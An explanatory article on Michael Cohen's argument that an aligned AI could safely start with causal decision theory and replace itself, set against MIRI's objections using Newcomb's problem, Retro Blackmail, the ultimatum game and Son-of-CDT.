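# Michael Cohen's Argument for Building AI as a Causal Decision Theorist

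## The case against causal decision theory for AI before 2018

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. In a 2019 forum post, the AI safety researcher Michael K. Cohen argued that people who build an AI with the right goals can safely start it with CDT, because it will replace itself with whatever program serves those goals best. He was answering researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, who held that agents with a better decision theory could exploit both the AI and its replacement. Their case was already several years old and rested mostly on a few small thought experiments.

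### The competing rules

An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, supposing that the agent performs the act. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this definition, but they disagree about what "supposing" means.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, taking the act as evidence about everything else. In formulas, with o for an outcome, U(o) for its utility and a for the act:

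EDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The first is an ordinary conditional probability, which measures how likely the outcome is given the news that the agent does a. The "do" in the second is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. The agent sets its own act to a in its causal model of the world, recomputes everything causally downstream of the act, and leaves the rest unchanged.

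The two formulas usually give the same answer. They can give different answers in Newcomb-like problems, where something outside the agent's causal control, such as a prediction or a copy's choice, is correlated with what the agent does. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the original, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A transparent box A holds $1,000. An opaque box B holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing if she expected it to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left.

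In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) gave the predictor 99% accuracy. For an EDT agent, taking only box B is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to box B being full, and its choice cannot change p. One box is therefore worth $1,000,000p and two boxes are worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so the agent takes both. The predictor almost certainly foresaw this and left box B empty, in which case the agent gets $1,000.

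Defenders of CDT accept that their agent ends up poorer. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* quotes the standard reply, from the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes the thousand, and Irene, who leaves it and is rich. He argues that Rachel can admit she wishes she were Irene's type, but that she is then wishing for the choice Irene faced, with a million in the box. Taking the thousand was the best Rachel could do given the choice she actually faced.

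EDT is not obviously a better choice. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an AI investor that sees a 0.4% chance of a corporate scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly, sends it a letter demanding $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would mean no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean a scandal and a loss of $150 million. Because it is an agent that pays, it receives the letter in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal. A CDT agent refuses because it recognizes that paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

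The MIRI researchers therefore wanted a rule that would have an agent take one box and also ignore the letter. Under functional decision theory (FDT), their best-known candidate, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent considers what would follow if its procedure output "one box". The predictor has in effect worked through the same procedure, so supposing a different output also changes her prediction. The agent therefore compares an expected $990,000 from taking one box with $11,000 from taking both.

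Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a related theory in which the agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. The programmer Wei Dai proposed it in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying would only lose the agent $100, so both CDT and EDT agents refuse. But the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so a UDT agent pays. Eliezer Yudkowsky groups FDT, UDT and similar theories under the name logical decision theory (LDT).

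All of them need logical counterfactuals, which suppose that a fixed algorithm gave a different output and describe what would then be true. For a deterministic program, such a supposition is contradictory, like supposing that 91 is prime, and nobody had a general method for working out what follows from it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves described this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

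### Defecting against a copy

Software designers have more reason to worry about copies than about predictors who fill boxes, since anyone can copy a program. Soares and Fallenstein therefore rely mainly on the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The two copies cannot communicate, and each knows that the other is identical. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the twin's.

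| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. The agent's act does not cause the twin's, so a CDT agent holds p fixed while it compares its options. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever p is, so the agent defects. The twin reasons the same way, and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

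The calculation gives weight to outcomes that cannot happen. Identical deterministic programs facing identical inputs always make the same choice, so the only possible payoffs are 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A causal decision theorist can grant this and still defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so.

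Soares and Fallenstein partly agree with that view. They think a programmer who can alter one of the copies after it has been made should make it defect, because her change affects only that copy. They disagree with CDT about a programmer who is writing the algorithm that both copies will run, who they think should not write one that defects. An AI developer is in the second programmer's position, which is much of the reason a philosophical dispute came to look like an engineering question.

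The twin need not be exact, either. Suppose the other player matches the agent's move with probability q. If the agent takes that correlation into account, its expected payoff is 2q from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q from defecting, so cooperating is better whenever q is above 75%. At 90%, the figure Soares and Fallenstein use, the expected payoffs are 1.8 and 1.2. They suggest that an AI could play such a game with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its move 90% of the time. Soares went further in a blog post, *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, which argues for the claim in its title.

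### Leaving the problem to the AI

A natural objection is that programmers don't need to settle this dispute, because the AI could settle it for itself. A capable AI that kept losing money because of its decision rule would presumably notice and change the rule.

Soares and Fallenstein address this objection and accept its first half. Yudkowsky had already observed in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) that, on a large class of problems, a causal decision-maker would choose to imitate an agent running his own theory, a forerunner of FDT. Consider a CDT agent that is about to be copied and then set against its copy. If it doesn't modify itself, both will defect and it will get 1. If it first rewrites itself into a program that cooperates with its copy, the copy will run the same program, both will cooperate, and it will get 2. The rewrite causes the better outcome, so CDT favours it.

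The problem arises if the agent fails to rewrite itself before it is copied. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the agent may rewrite itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, each copy may rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play at time 4. At time 1 the agent chooses the rewrite, for the reason just given. If it somehow fails to carry out that choice, each copy declines to rewrite itself at time 3, even though it has the same goals, the same intelligence and the same game ahead of it. The other copy now exists separately and its choice is causally independent, so the comparison is again 2p against 2p + 1. This calculation does not include the fact that both copies will decide alike.

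So the moment of copying matters, not the moment of play. The coin-toss case has the same structure. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, a CDT agent will commit to handing over the $100 if asked before the predictor scans it. After the scan it refuses, even while the result of the toss is still unknown.

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself would choose a successor that does whatever has the best causal consequences as seen from the moment of rewriting. Such a successor does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after the rewrite and badly in every one that began before. Arbital calls this successor Son-of-CDT and gives the example of an agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and faces Newcomb's problem at 9am. If the predictor scans the agent at 8am, the choice of successor at 7am causally affects the scan, so the agent chooses a successor that takes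 one box. If the predictor scanned it at 6am, the agent chooses a successor that takes both.

The predictor may be equally accurate in both cases. From the 6am scan, she can work out that the agent will rewrite itself at 7am, and into what. With 99% accuracy and the usual amounts in the boxes, the successor averages $990,000 when she uses the later scan and $11,000 when she uses the earlier one. Arbital's description is a general expectation, not a theorem, and later writers, including Cohen, dispute whether it fits.

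### Retro Blackmail

A weakness confined to situations that began in the past sounds like one that would fade with time. Soares and Fallenstein's reply is that anybody who holds the AI's original source code can create such a situation at any later date. Their example is the Retro Blackmail problem:

1. A researcher, honest and an excellent predictor of AI systems, obtains the original source code of a wealthy AI.
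2. The AI knows this, and has an opportunity to rewrite itself so that it will refuse any demand.
3. The researcher, working from the original code, predicts what the AI will do, including whether it will take that opportunity.
4. If confident of being paid, the researcher releases a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI hands over $100 million. Otherwise the researcher does nothing.

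An AI whose original code leads it to refuse never faces the virus and loses nothing. At the second step, however, a CDT agent treats the probability r that the researcher releases the virus as fixed, because the researcher's decision depends on a prediction drawn from the original code, and rewriting the code now can't causally affect that prediction. Rewriting costs $150 million × r in expectation, while staying willing to pay costs $100 million × r, so the agent doesn't rewrite itself. The researcher, having followed the same reasoning through the code, is confident that the agent will pay, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

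Replacing itself with Son-of-CDT long before the researcher came along would not help the AI. The original code existed before the replacement, so Son-of-CDT would treat the correlation with a prediction based on that code as CDT would, and it would also pay. Soares and Fallenstein add that a CDT agent might even spend money to stay vulnerable. If the agent is certain that its simulated counterpart goes unpatched, it calculates that a patch would turn a $100 million loss into a $150 million one, so it would pay $49 million to prevent the patch.

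Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with a version of UDT that searches for proofs. It ranks the outcomes from best to worst (lose nothing, lose $100 million, lose $150 million) and looks for a policy that provably leads to the best one. The agent refuses to pay because refusing provably leads to losing nothing, while paying does not, since the blackmailer's model of the agent would also pay. The same paper shows that this method is fragile. If a program always outputs "Low", one can prove that outputting "Medium" would lead to the best possible result, because anything follows from a false supposition. Soares and Fallenstein had therefore found a flaw in CDT but did not have a finished replacement.

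The example also requires the blackmailer to decide from the AI's original code alone. If the researcher inspected the AI's current program before releasing the virus, rewriting that program would causally affect the decision, and a CDT agent would rewrite it at once. Retro Blackmail therefore shows that a CDT agent and its successor can both be exploited in a way that neither would choose to fix. Soares and Fallenstein do not estimate how often a real AI would meet someone who could predict its behavior even after it rewrote itself, but who would not inspect the new code.

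Soares and Fallenstein used the example to answer the objection about delegation. An AI improves itself by the standards it already has. If those standards ignore the correlation between its choice and a prediction made from its old code, the AI will not start to count that correlation however intelligent it becomes, because its standards give it no reason to. Its builders would then have to choose a sound way of evaluating acts as well as the right preferences. Soares and Fallenstein did allow for an indirect route, in which the AI works out which decision theory humans would have wanted after longer thought, but its builders would still have to trust the AI's first decision theory to carry out that task.

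Yudkowsky and Soares later added a philosophical objection, arguing that a correct theory of rational choice ought to endorse its own use and that CDT does not. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept this inconsistency and regard it as rational. For someone building an AI, the more pressing worry was that a CDT agent would lose money to blackmailers. In 2018 Yudkowsky restated that worry for Cohen as a claim about which player would get the better of the other in an ultimatum game.

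## Cohen's argument, 2018–2019

Cohen studies the conditions under which AI agents that plan far ahead would escape human control. CHAI's *Our People*, the staff page of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2018, Cohen started a Facebook thread in which he and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI's first decision theory matters. He agreed with MIRI on almost every other point, but he was more than 99% sure that an aligned, superintelligent CDT agent would bring about an "existential win", roughly meaning that humanity would survive with its long-term prospects intact. He understood that the agent would soon replace itself, and he was willing to trust any successor it handed power to.

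Yudkowsky replied that an LDT agent could take nearly all the gains from any trade with a CDT agent, and could do the same to whatever the CDT agent built. His example was the ultimatum game.

### The ultimatum game

A proposer offers a responder some part of $10. If the responder accepts, it gets the offer and the proposer keeps the rest. If it refuses, both get nothing. They play only once.

Suppose the CDT agent is the responder and the offer is one cent. Accepting makes the agent a cent richer, so it accepts. A proposer who can predict this will offer one cent and keep $9.99.

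Now suppose the CDT agent is the proposer, and the responder has committed itself to refusing anything below $9.99, perhaps by revealing its source code. The proposer has these options:

| Offer | Response | Proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $9.99 | Refuse | $0 |
| $9.99 | Accept | $0.01 |
| $10 | Accept | $0 |

The CDT agent offers $9.99 and keeps one cent. An LDT opponent therefore gets $9.99 in either role.

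Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) had worked through the same case in whole dollars, where the LDT agent gets $9. An LDT responder takes into account that the proposer predicts its likely replies before choosing an offer, so a policy of refusing low offers can raise the offer. A CDT responder that has already received an offer ignores this effect, because refusing now can't change the offer.

The outcome is less clear when two LDT agents meet. Each would like to commit to a demand first, but neither has an obvious way to do so. Yudkowsky had no formal solution, but he informally suggested that a responder who considers $5 fair should accept lower offers with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. For example, it might accept $4 about 83% of the time, which leaves the proposer with slightly less than $5 on average. A proposer facing a responder who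 insists on $9 could offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The responder would then average $4.50, less than it would get from an even split.

Some ways of bargaining make bullying unprofitable, so a CDT agent that expects to meet bullies would seem to have strong reason to build a successor that bargains in one of those ways.

### Replacement before a rival exists

Cohen raised the possibility in the thread that, if a CDT agent could rewrite itself freely and no other artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed yet, it might work all this out and replace itself with something unexploitable before a dangerous adversary came along.

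Yudkowsky said no, because an LDT agent, even one created much later, can simulate the CDT agent's original reasoning and settle on refusing offers below $9.99 from anything the CDT agent builds. The CDT agent foresees this refusal and finds no physical act that would change it, so it builds a successor that pays $9.99. This has the same structure as Retro Blackmail, with a hard bargainer in place of the virus. In Yudkowsky's summary, CDT agents and the agents they build "lose all the precommitment wars".

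Suppose the CDT agent can build either a firm successor, which never offers more than $5, or a compliant one, which offers whatever the responder demands. If the LDT agent will refuse low offers whichever successor it meets, the firm successor gets nothing and the compliant one gets a cent. If the LDT agent will instead adjust to the successor it meets, the firm successor gets $5 and the compliant one still gets a cent. If the probability that the LDT agent will adjust is s, the firm successor has an expected payoff of $5s and the compliant one $0.01, so the CDT agent builds the firm successor whenever s is above 0.2%.

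Yudkowsky's prediction therefore holds only if the CDT agent is at least 99.8% sure that the LDT agent would keep refusing offers from something that will never pay. Two superintelligences that could follow each other's reasoning exactly might reach that confidence. It is harder to see how a CDT agent could be that confident about an adversary nobody has built yet.

Yudkowsky thought the first AGI should carry out some limited task that stops the next, unaligned AGI, built perhaps three months later, from destroying the world. He thought developers could plausibly use a CDT agent for this, so long as it thought only about a bounded range of things near to it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every domain, and could not lose these limits by freely modifying itself. He considered CDT unsuitable for ambitious projects such as coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal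 that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. But he also thought nobody should attempt such a project with a first AGI.

He added that even the developers of a limited CDT system should understand LDT, so that they would know which kinds of thinking to restrict. He compared them to programmers choosing between the sorting algorithms mergesort and quicksort. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug, and would trust one much less who chose mergesort because it was the best algorithm they thought they could understand.

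The analogy is a good reason to study decision theory before launching a CDT agent. But it does not bear on whether Cohen's agent would fail, because Cohen wanted the agent to be free to rewrite itself and was not proposing a limited system with carefully chosen restrictions. Yudkowsky would not have let the agent rewrite itself.

As a fallback, Cohen argued that if the first AGI is unbounded, it will gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from ever building anything that could challenge it. He later extended this argument to bounded systems. A bounded AGI would bring about an existential win only if it could prevent all such challengers, and once its developers had worked out how to make it do that, a better decision theory would add nothing.

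Cohen admitted that resting his case on this fallback would be "a good deal of capitulation". He would be granting that an LDT rival would beat the CDT agent and relying on the two never meeting. Even an AI that controlled the Earth might meet a rival from elsewhere. In an earlier forum discussion, one participant suggested that the first AGI would probably win anyway, and another replied that the worry was about alien AIs.

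### The premises of the 2019 post

Cohen's 2019 post does without the fallback. Its main argument has five steps:

1. If the programmers' choice of code affects the world only through the actions that the agent then takes, the best code for a given utility function is that of a CDT agent.
2. If the code can affect the world in other ways, for instance because other agents read it and react, the best code depends on what the world is like.
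3. A CDT agent can shut down its own program and cause another to run, and it will do this if it expects a better outcome. When it chooses the new program, it considers every way in which running that program would affect the world.
4. Son-of-CDT is therefore the program whose running best converts the available energy, hardware, sensors and actuators into utility.
5. Programmers who can write down the right utility function need only run a CDT agent, which will find that program and install it.

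Suppose an AI is about to meet a trading partner who reads its code and deals only with FDT agents. The deal is worth $100, and rewriting its own code costs the AI $1. The AI gets nothing if it keeps its CDT program and $99 if it installs an FDT program, so it installs one. If the partner instead has a grudge against FDT agents and will deal with anyone else, the AI keeps its CDT program and gets $100. Cohen has cases like this in mind when he writes that Son-of-CDT would take into account agents with vendettas against particular programs, and that it would probably have no simple general formula.

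The most attractive part of the argument is that the AI may be able to find out which partner it will meet before it commits itself, while the programmers don't know. A CDT agent can install FDT if that turns out to be the best program to run, or another program if that is better. A team that starts with FDT has to hope that it chose correctly, or that its agent will also be willing to change.

In the fourth step, Son-of-CDT is "best" only from the moment of replacement onwards. It can still do badly against a predictor who examined the original agent before then, as in Arbital's example of the 6am scan. Cohen's conclusion therefore needs the further assumption that nobody has already based an important decision on a prediction from the AI's original code. The replies to his post discussed whether that would be true of code that people can read before launch.

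Yudkowsky's claim about the ultimatum game poses a separate problem for Cohen's argument. If LDT agents will exploit anything that a CDT agent builds, then even the best program available to the CDT agent is not much good. Cohen spent much of the post on this claim.

### Which agents are the offspring?

A CDT agent could install its successor on its own computer, run it on a machine on the other side of the world, or persuade an engineer to write it ten years later. If the CDT agent can bring about a competent agent that shares its goals and escapes bullying, it will do so. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore true only if LDT agents bully every agent that the CDT agent could have helped to bring about. Cohen asked how an LDT agent could identify these "offspring", and considered three definitions.

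The broadest definition covers every agent that comes into existence after a CDT agent has existed. No successor could escape it, but it also covers agents that aren't successors. Humans who follow CDT have already existed, so an LDT agent using this definition would demand $9.99 from every AI built by people from now on, including one that runs FDT. LDT agents built on Earth would also have to bully one another.

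A narrower definition of offspring covers only later agents whose utility functions resemble that of the earlier CDT agent. This would exclude an AI with alien goals. But the aim of alignment is to build an AI with human-like goals, and some humans have been causal decision theorists. Every aligned AI would therefore count as offspring, whatever decision theory its builders gave it.

Cohen's last definition covers agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, as judged by some rough rule, and any agents that those agents made on purpose, through all later generations. It has to include later generations because a CDT agent could otherwise avoid the definition by building an intermediary to build the final successor. But this means the definition also applies through human families and research teams. An AGI is a purposeful descendant of a causal decision theorist if one engineer on the project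 follows CDT, used to follow it and deliberately gave it up, or had an ancestor who followed it and every birth in between was planned. Cohen believed that such people were already doing research that would contribute to AGI. In the 2018 thread he had asked whether an LDT agent would offer one cent to another LDT agent because its human creator had a CDT ancestor.

Under each of these definitions, building an FDT agent gives no protection. Either LDT agents bully every AI that humans could build, and the choice of decision theory makes no difference, or they don't bully Son-of-CDT. Cohen thought the second was much more likely.

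Yudkowsky had already defined Son-of-CDT in the thread without mentioning ancestry, as a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to converge on and that is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen answered that Son-of-CDT "could be literally anything", since the CDT agent would choose it based on the adversaries it expected. If LDT agents treated some available program fairly, the CDT agent would build that program.

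This answer works well if the LDT agent reacts to the successor's program, but less well if it reacts to its own prediction of how the original CDT agent would choose. It could then refuse low offers from any agent whose builder would respond to the refusal by building something compliant. An FDT agent whose builders would not have given in would be safe, even if the builders' grandparents were causal decision theorists. None of Cohen's three definitions matches this rule, so his argument from human ancestry does not defeat it. But the rule is hard to apply, because the LDT agent has to know who built the agent it faces and how that builder reasoned.

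### Hidden histories and threats against other lineages

Linda Linsefors, another participant in the 2018 thread, asked how the LDT agent would get this information. She argued that a successor could pretend it had always been like an LDT agent, or leave the other side unsure where it came from. With the right modifications, the successor would then no longer be exploitable.

Uncertainty alone can make bullying a bad policy. Suppose an LDT responder cannot tell proposers apart. A fraction f of them will pay $9.99 if it insists, and the rest never offer more than $5. Insisting earns an average of $9.99f. If the responder accepts even splits instead, and every proposer then offers one, it earns $5 each time. Insisting is better only if more than half of the proposers would give in. A CDT agent that knows this has a causal reason to build a successor that never offers more than $5, and to conceal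 that successor's past.

Linsefors's point is weaker if superintelligences can reconstruct each other's histories, a possibility raised in the older forum discussion. One participant imagined aliens that modify themselves to start a mutually destructive war with any AI of CDT descent unless it surrenders 99% of its resources. Another doubted that the aliens could prove they had done so. The only proof he could think of required the target to lend them secure hardware that would record the modification, and a CDT agent could rewrite itself before handing the hardware over. The first participant replied that a sufficiently powerful AI might deduce the aliens' code by simulating the universe from its beginning. Others objected that a simulation would not tell the AI which part of the universe it was in, and that quantum events are random. The first participant granted that the idea depended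 on the available evidence and called it plausible but by no means certain.

The doubter in that discussion also asked why CDT should be a special target, since the aliens could just as well threaten the descendants of a UDT agent, or of any AI whose designer had used ideas from a particular website. He was told that a threat against a CDT agent is sure to look profitable, whereas a UDT agent would consider that its own willingness to give in makes the threat worthwhile, and might refuse, though nobody had fully specified UDT. This is a real difference, but it lies in how the target responds, not in its ancestry. A CDT agent that expects new threats can also build a successor that refuses them, so the difference remains only for threats that the CDT agent regards as already settled.

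### An unfair problem

Cohen added that bullying Son-of-CDT would be unfair by the standard of FDT's own defenders. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if its outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason. A mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT poses an unfair problem, so FDT isn't shown to be a bad theory when its followers get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every problem, and claim only that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT across fair problems if the agent's beliefs are accurate.

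Suppose two agents run the same program and make the same offers, but only one had a CDT parent. If an LDT agent accepts $5 from one and demands $9.99 from the other, their outcomes differ only because of their ancestry. An FDT advocate who disregards grudges against FDT agents can't consistently treat this grudge as a point against CDT.

It is harder to call the problem unfair if the LDT agent acts on a prediction that the CDT parent will give in. The definition of fairness does not specify when a problem begins. If this one begins when the parent chooses a successor, it looks fair because the outcome depends on the parent's behavior within the problem, but if it begins when the successor makes its offer, it looks unfair because the outcome depends on something that happened earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have not made the notion of fairness precise, and they raise another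 difficulty with it. A game could punish anyone who acts as a copy of a certain FDT agent would act. That agent would always lose, even though the rule of the game refers only to actions.

Cohen put little weight on the point. He doubted the value of research that ignores unfair problems, since a real AI might well meet an agent with a grudge. His proposal doesn't need to exclude such problems, because a CDT agent would take the grudge into account when choosing its successor.

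### What Cohen wanted researchers to study

Cohen started the 2018 thread because he wanted to move research effort from decision theory to three other problems. Ontology identification is the problem of finding, within an AI's model of the world, the things its goals are supposed to refer to. Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent should learn about a world it is physically part of. Work on generalizable environmental goals tries to make an AI pursue states of the world itself, not just favorable sensor readings. Cohen said he would be fairly surprised if anyone built an aligned AGI without understanding how to solve these problems.

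His priorities fit his argument about replacement. A CDT agent has a reason to improve its decision procedure, because a better one would help it achieve its goals, but it has no such reason to correct goals that its programmers specified badly, since those goals are right by its own standards. In another comment from 2018, Yudkowsky wrote that both decision theory and utility functions have parts that humans want and that an AI will not necessarily arrive at by improving itself.

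## Replies from defenders of functional and updateless decision theory, 2019–2024

A commenter under Cohen's post objected that Son-of-CDT would probably still choose badly in any Newcomb-like problem its parent was "born into". A CDT agent sees no benefit in building a successor that handles such a problem differently, because its choice of successor cannot change a correlation that already exists.

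Cohen asked why the CDT agent wouldn't build a better-behaved agent, if one was possible. The commenter replied that an agent already in a twin prisoner's dilemma has no causal reason to rewrite itself as a cooperator. Cohen granted that a CDT agent would lose in such cases while it was running, but he thought this hardly mattered because a better agent would soon take over.

### A dilemma that never ends

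The commenter replied that there is one such dilemma that neither the CDT agent nor any of its successors would ever leave. The idea comes from Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). Some decision theorists hold that one should cooperate with an opponent who is similar enough, because this makes the opponent more likely to cooperate too. If the universe is very large, or is one of many, it probably contains distant civilizations whose members reason much as we do. Oesterheld argues that if we care about what happens there, we should take the values of some of those distant agents into account, because this makes them more likely to do the same for us.

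Suppose two AIs are in regions that can never affect each other. Each can spend a spare resource on its own goals, which is worth 1 to it, or on the other's goals, which is worth 3 to the other. Each gets 3 if both help and 1 if neither does. Let q₁ be the probability that the other AI helps given that this one helps, and q₀ the probability that it helps given that this one doesn't. Helping has an expected value of 3q₁ and not helping has an expected value of 1 + 3q₀, so helping is better if q₁ exceeds q₀ by more than a third. A CDT agent uses the same probability in both cases, so it never helps. It also has no reason to build a successor that helps, since nothing it builds will affect the other region.

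The commenter believed that the multiverse contains most of the value we could create, so that starting with CDT could be a catastrophic loss. That conclusion also requires the AI's goals to extend to places it can't reach, which depends on what its programmers write down. And it requires the correlation to be strong enough, which is much less obvious for an alien AI with a different history than for an exact copy.

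Cohen thought that nothing anyone does improves places beyond their causal reach, and that the first task was to avoid destroying the world we live in. People sometimes say that choosing what kind of agent to be also settles what similar agents do elsewhere. Cohen replied that editing one's decision procedure is an action like any other and has only causal consequences. It changes which algorithm a brain runs, he said, but not the output of any algorithm, because those outputs are mathematical facts. He asked a commenter which axioms they hoped to change.

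The commenter said that Cohen must then defect against his own twin, and Cohen said he would. He would rather be someone who cooperated, but he saw no way to become one "without lobotomizing myself", since he couldn't stop noticing an argument he thought valid. He explained the wish as the preference anyone would have for playing against a cooperator. Similarly, someone who expected to meet a madman who would destroy the world if he found a good person would wish to be bad.

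The commenter agreed that nobody can change mathematics but would still cooperate, and compared Cohen's argument to that of a man who says the future is already fixed and then walks off a cliff. The commenter also argued that causal counterfactuals are as fictitious as logical ones, because the agent will do only one thing and the alternatives it considers never happen. Cohen thought causal counterfactuals were much less fictitious, because the world depends on what he does and mathematics does not.

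Cohen's distinction is harder to draw for a deterministic AI, because the output of its program is itself a mathematical fact. To suppose that the AI acts differently, one must suppose something false. Under FDT, one supposes that the program has a different output, which also changes the twin's move. Under CDT, one in effect supposes that this one machine departs from its program, so the twin's move stays the same.

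This puts the two theories on a more equal footing, but it doesn't establish that FDT's supposition is the right one. A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay about the twin case considered twins who are already known to have defected. Supposing that the first twin cooperated contradicts their program, and anything follows from a contradiction, so one can formally prove both that the second would have cooperated and that the second would still have defected. FDT needs a principled reason to use the first proof and discard the second.

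Cohen's point in favor of CDT was practical. He expected that an aligned FDT agent would probably be fine, but no better than a CDT agent that had replaced itself, and nobody had fully defined an FDT agent. The commenter saw no advantage in running CDT instead of FDT if researchers had first solved FDT's problems. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Cohen was talking about a choice that developers might face before anyone had solved those problems.

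### What a CDT agent would build

Both sides had been making assumptions about Son-of-CDT, the successor a CDT agent would design for itself. In Arbital's example, a CDT agent rewrites itself at 7am, and its successor follows LDT about correlations formed after 7am and CDT about earlier ones.

One forum participant doubted this, imagining a CDT agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and can keep control, hand over to a successor that follows the 7am rule, or hand over to a full LDT agent. The participant argued that the CDT agent should choose the LDT agent, which would collect more resources in Newcomb-like problems that began before the handover and turn them into more paperclips.

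The reply was that the CDT agent calculates differently. If a predictor filled the boxes at 6am, the agent assigns the same probability p to box B being full whichever successor it builds. It values an LDT successor at $1,000,000p and a successor that follows the 7am rule at $1,000,000p + $1,000. In problems that begin after the handover, both successors take one box and do equally well, so the CDT agent prefers the one that follows the rule for the extra $1,000. If it saw a benefit in having a successor take one box, it would see the same benefit in taking one box itself, because neither CDT nor LDT treats building a successor as a special kind of act. The doubter then conceded the point, having tacitly assumed that creating a successor would make the predictor revise her prediction and refill the boxes.

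According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any agents the successor builds keep the same 7am cut-off, so later generations have the same problem. The cut-off also leads to odd distinctions. Two predictors might make the same correct forecast, one by examining the new program and the other by working forward from a snapshot of the old one. The successor takes one box from the first and two from the second.

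The 7am rule assumes that other agents respond only to what the successor does. If a CDT agent expected big rewards for programs whose names came early in the alphabet, it would give its successor such a name. This partly reconciles Yudkowsky's and Cohen's 2018 positions. Cohen was right that the successor's code depends on whom the CDT agent expects to meet. But the CDT agent will never choose that code to influence predictions that others have already made, which is the predictable weakness Yudkowsky had in mind.

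A second exchange under Carlsmith's essay applied the point to people. In an invented dialogue, two firm believers in CDT realize they would benefit from committing, before any predictor examines them, to taking one box, and ask why they shouldn't simply decide to do so now. Another commenter replied that this would help only against predictors who examine them after the conversation, and concluded that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself.

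"Fix" here means fix by FDT's standards, since the CDT agent sees nothing left to repair. Updateless agents also have trouble with their starting point. Wei Dai has pointed out that a UDT agent must do some thinking before it settles on a policy, and someone must decide how much. With too little thinking, its policy may rest on terrible guesses, but with too much it may learn facts, such as other AIs' existing commitments, that weaken its bargaining position. When several teams are building AIs, each has an incentive to shorten this stage so that its own AI commits sooner.

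### Code that someone reads before launch

In the thread under his post, Cohen asked what non-causal consequences building a CDT agent could have, since as far as he could tell its designers were not themselves in "some weird decision problem". A commenter mentioned Newcomb-like problems that could arise around AI development, when people can run an AI's code to predict its actions. Such problems can weaken Cohen's argument even without any non-causal consequences.

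In one hypothetical, a team finishes an AI's code on Monday and launches it on Tuesday. The AI may replace itself on Wednesday, and on Thursday the program then running faces Newcomb's problem with the usual amounts. The predictor, who never errs, may fill the boxes on Monday night, after reading the launch code, or on Wednesday night, after reading the successor's.

| Launch code | Predictor reads launch code | Predictor reads successor |
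|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **FDT** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the predictor reads the successor's code, the CDT agent builds a program that takes one box, and the designers lose nothing by having started with CDT. If she reads the launch code instead, the boxes are already full or empty by Wednesday, so the CDT agent builds a program that takes both. The predictor has foreseen this, and the designers lose $999,000.

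The designers can work this out using CDT alone. Their choice of code on Monday morning will cause the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty, so committed causal decision theorists would choose the FDT code. Cohen allows for this in his second premise, that the best code depends on the world whenever code has effects other than through the agent's actions. The problem is his last step, in which the designers leave the choice of program to a CDT agent, who chooses two days later, after the effect has happened. Cohen did make an exception for the period before the CDT agent replaces itself, but he was thinking of bad choices the agent might make then. Here the agent makes no bad choice until Wednesday, and the loss comes from what someone else did on Monday.

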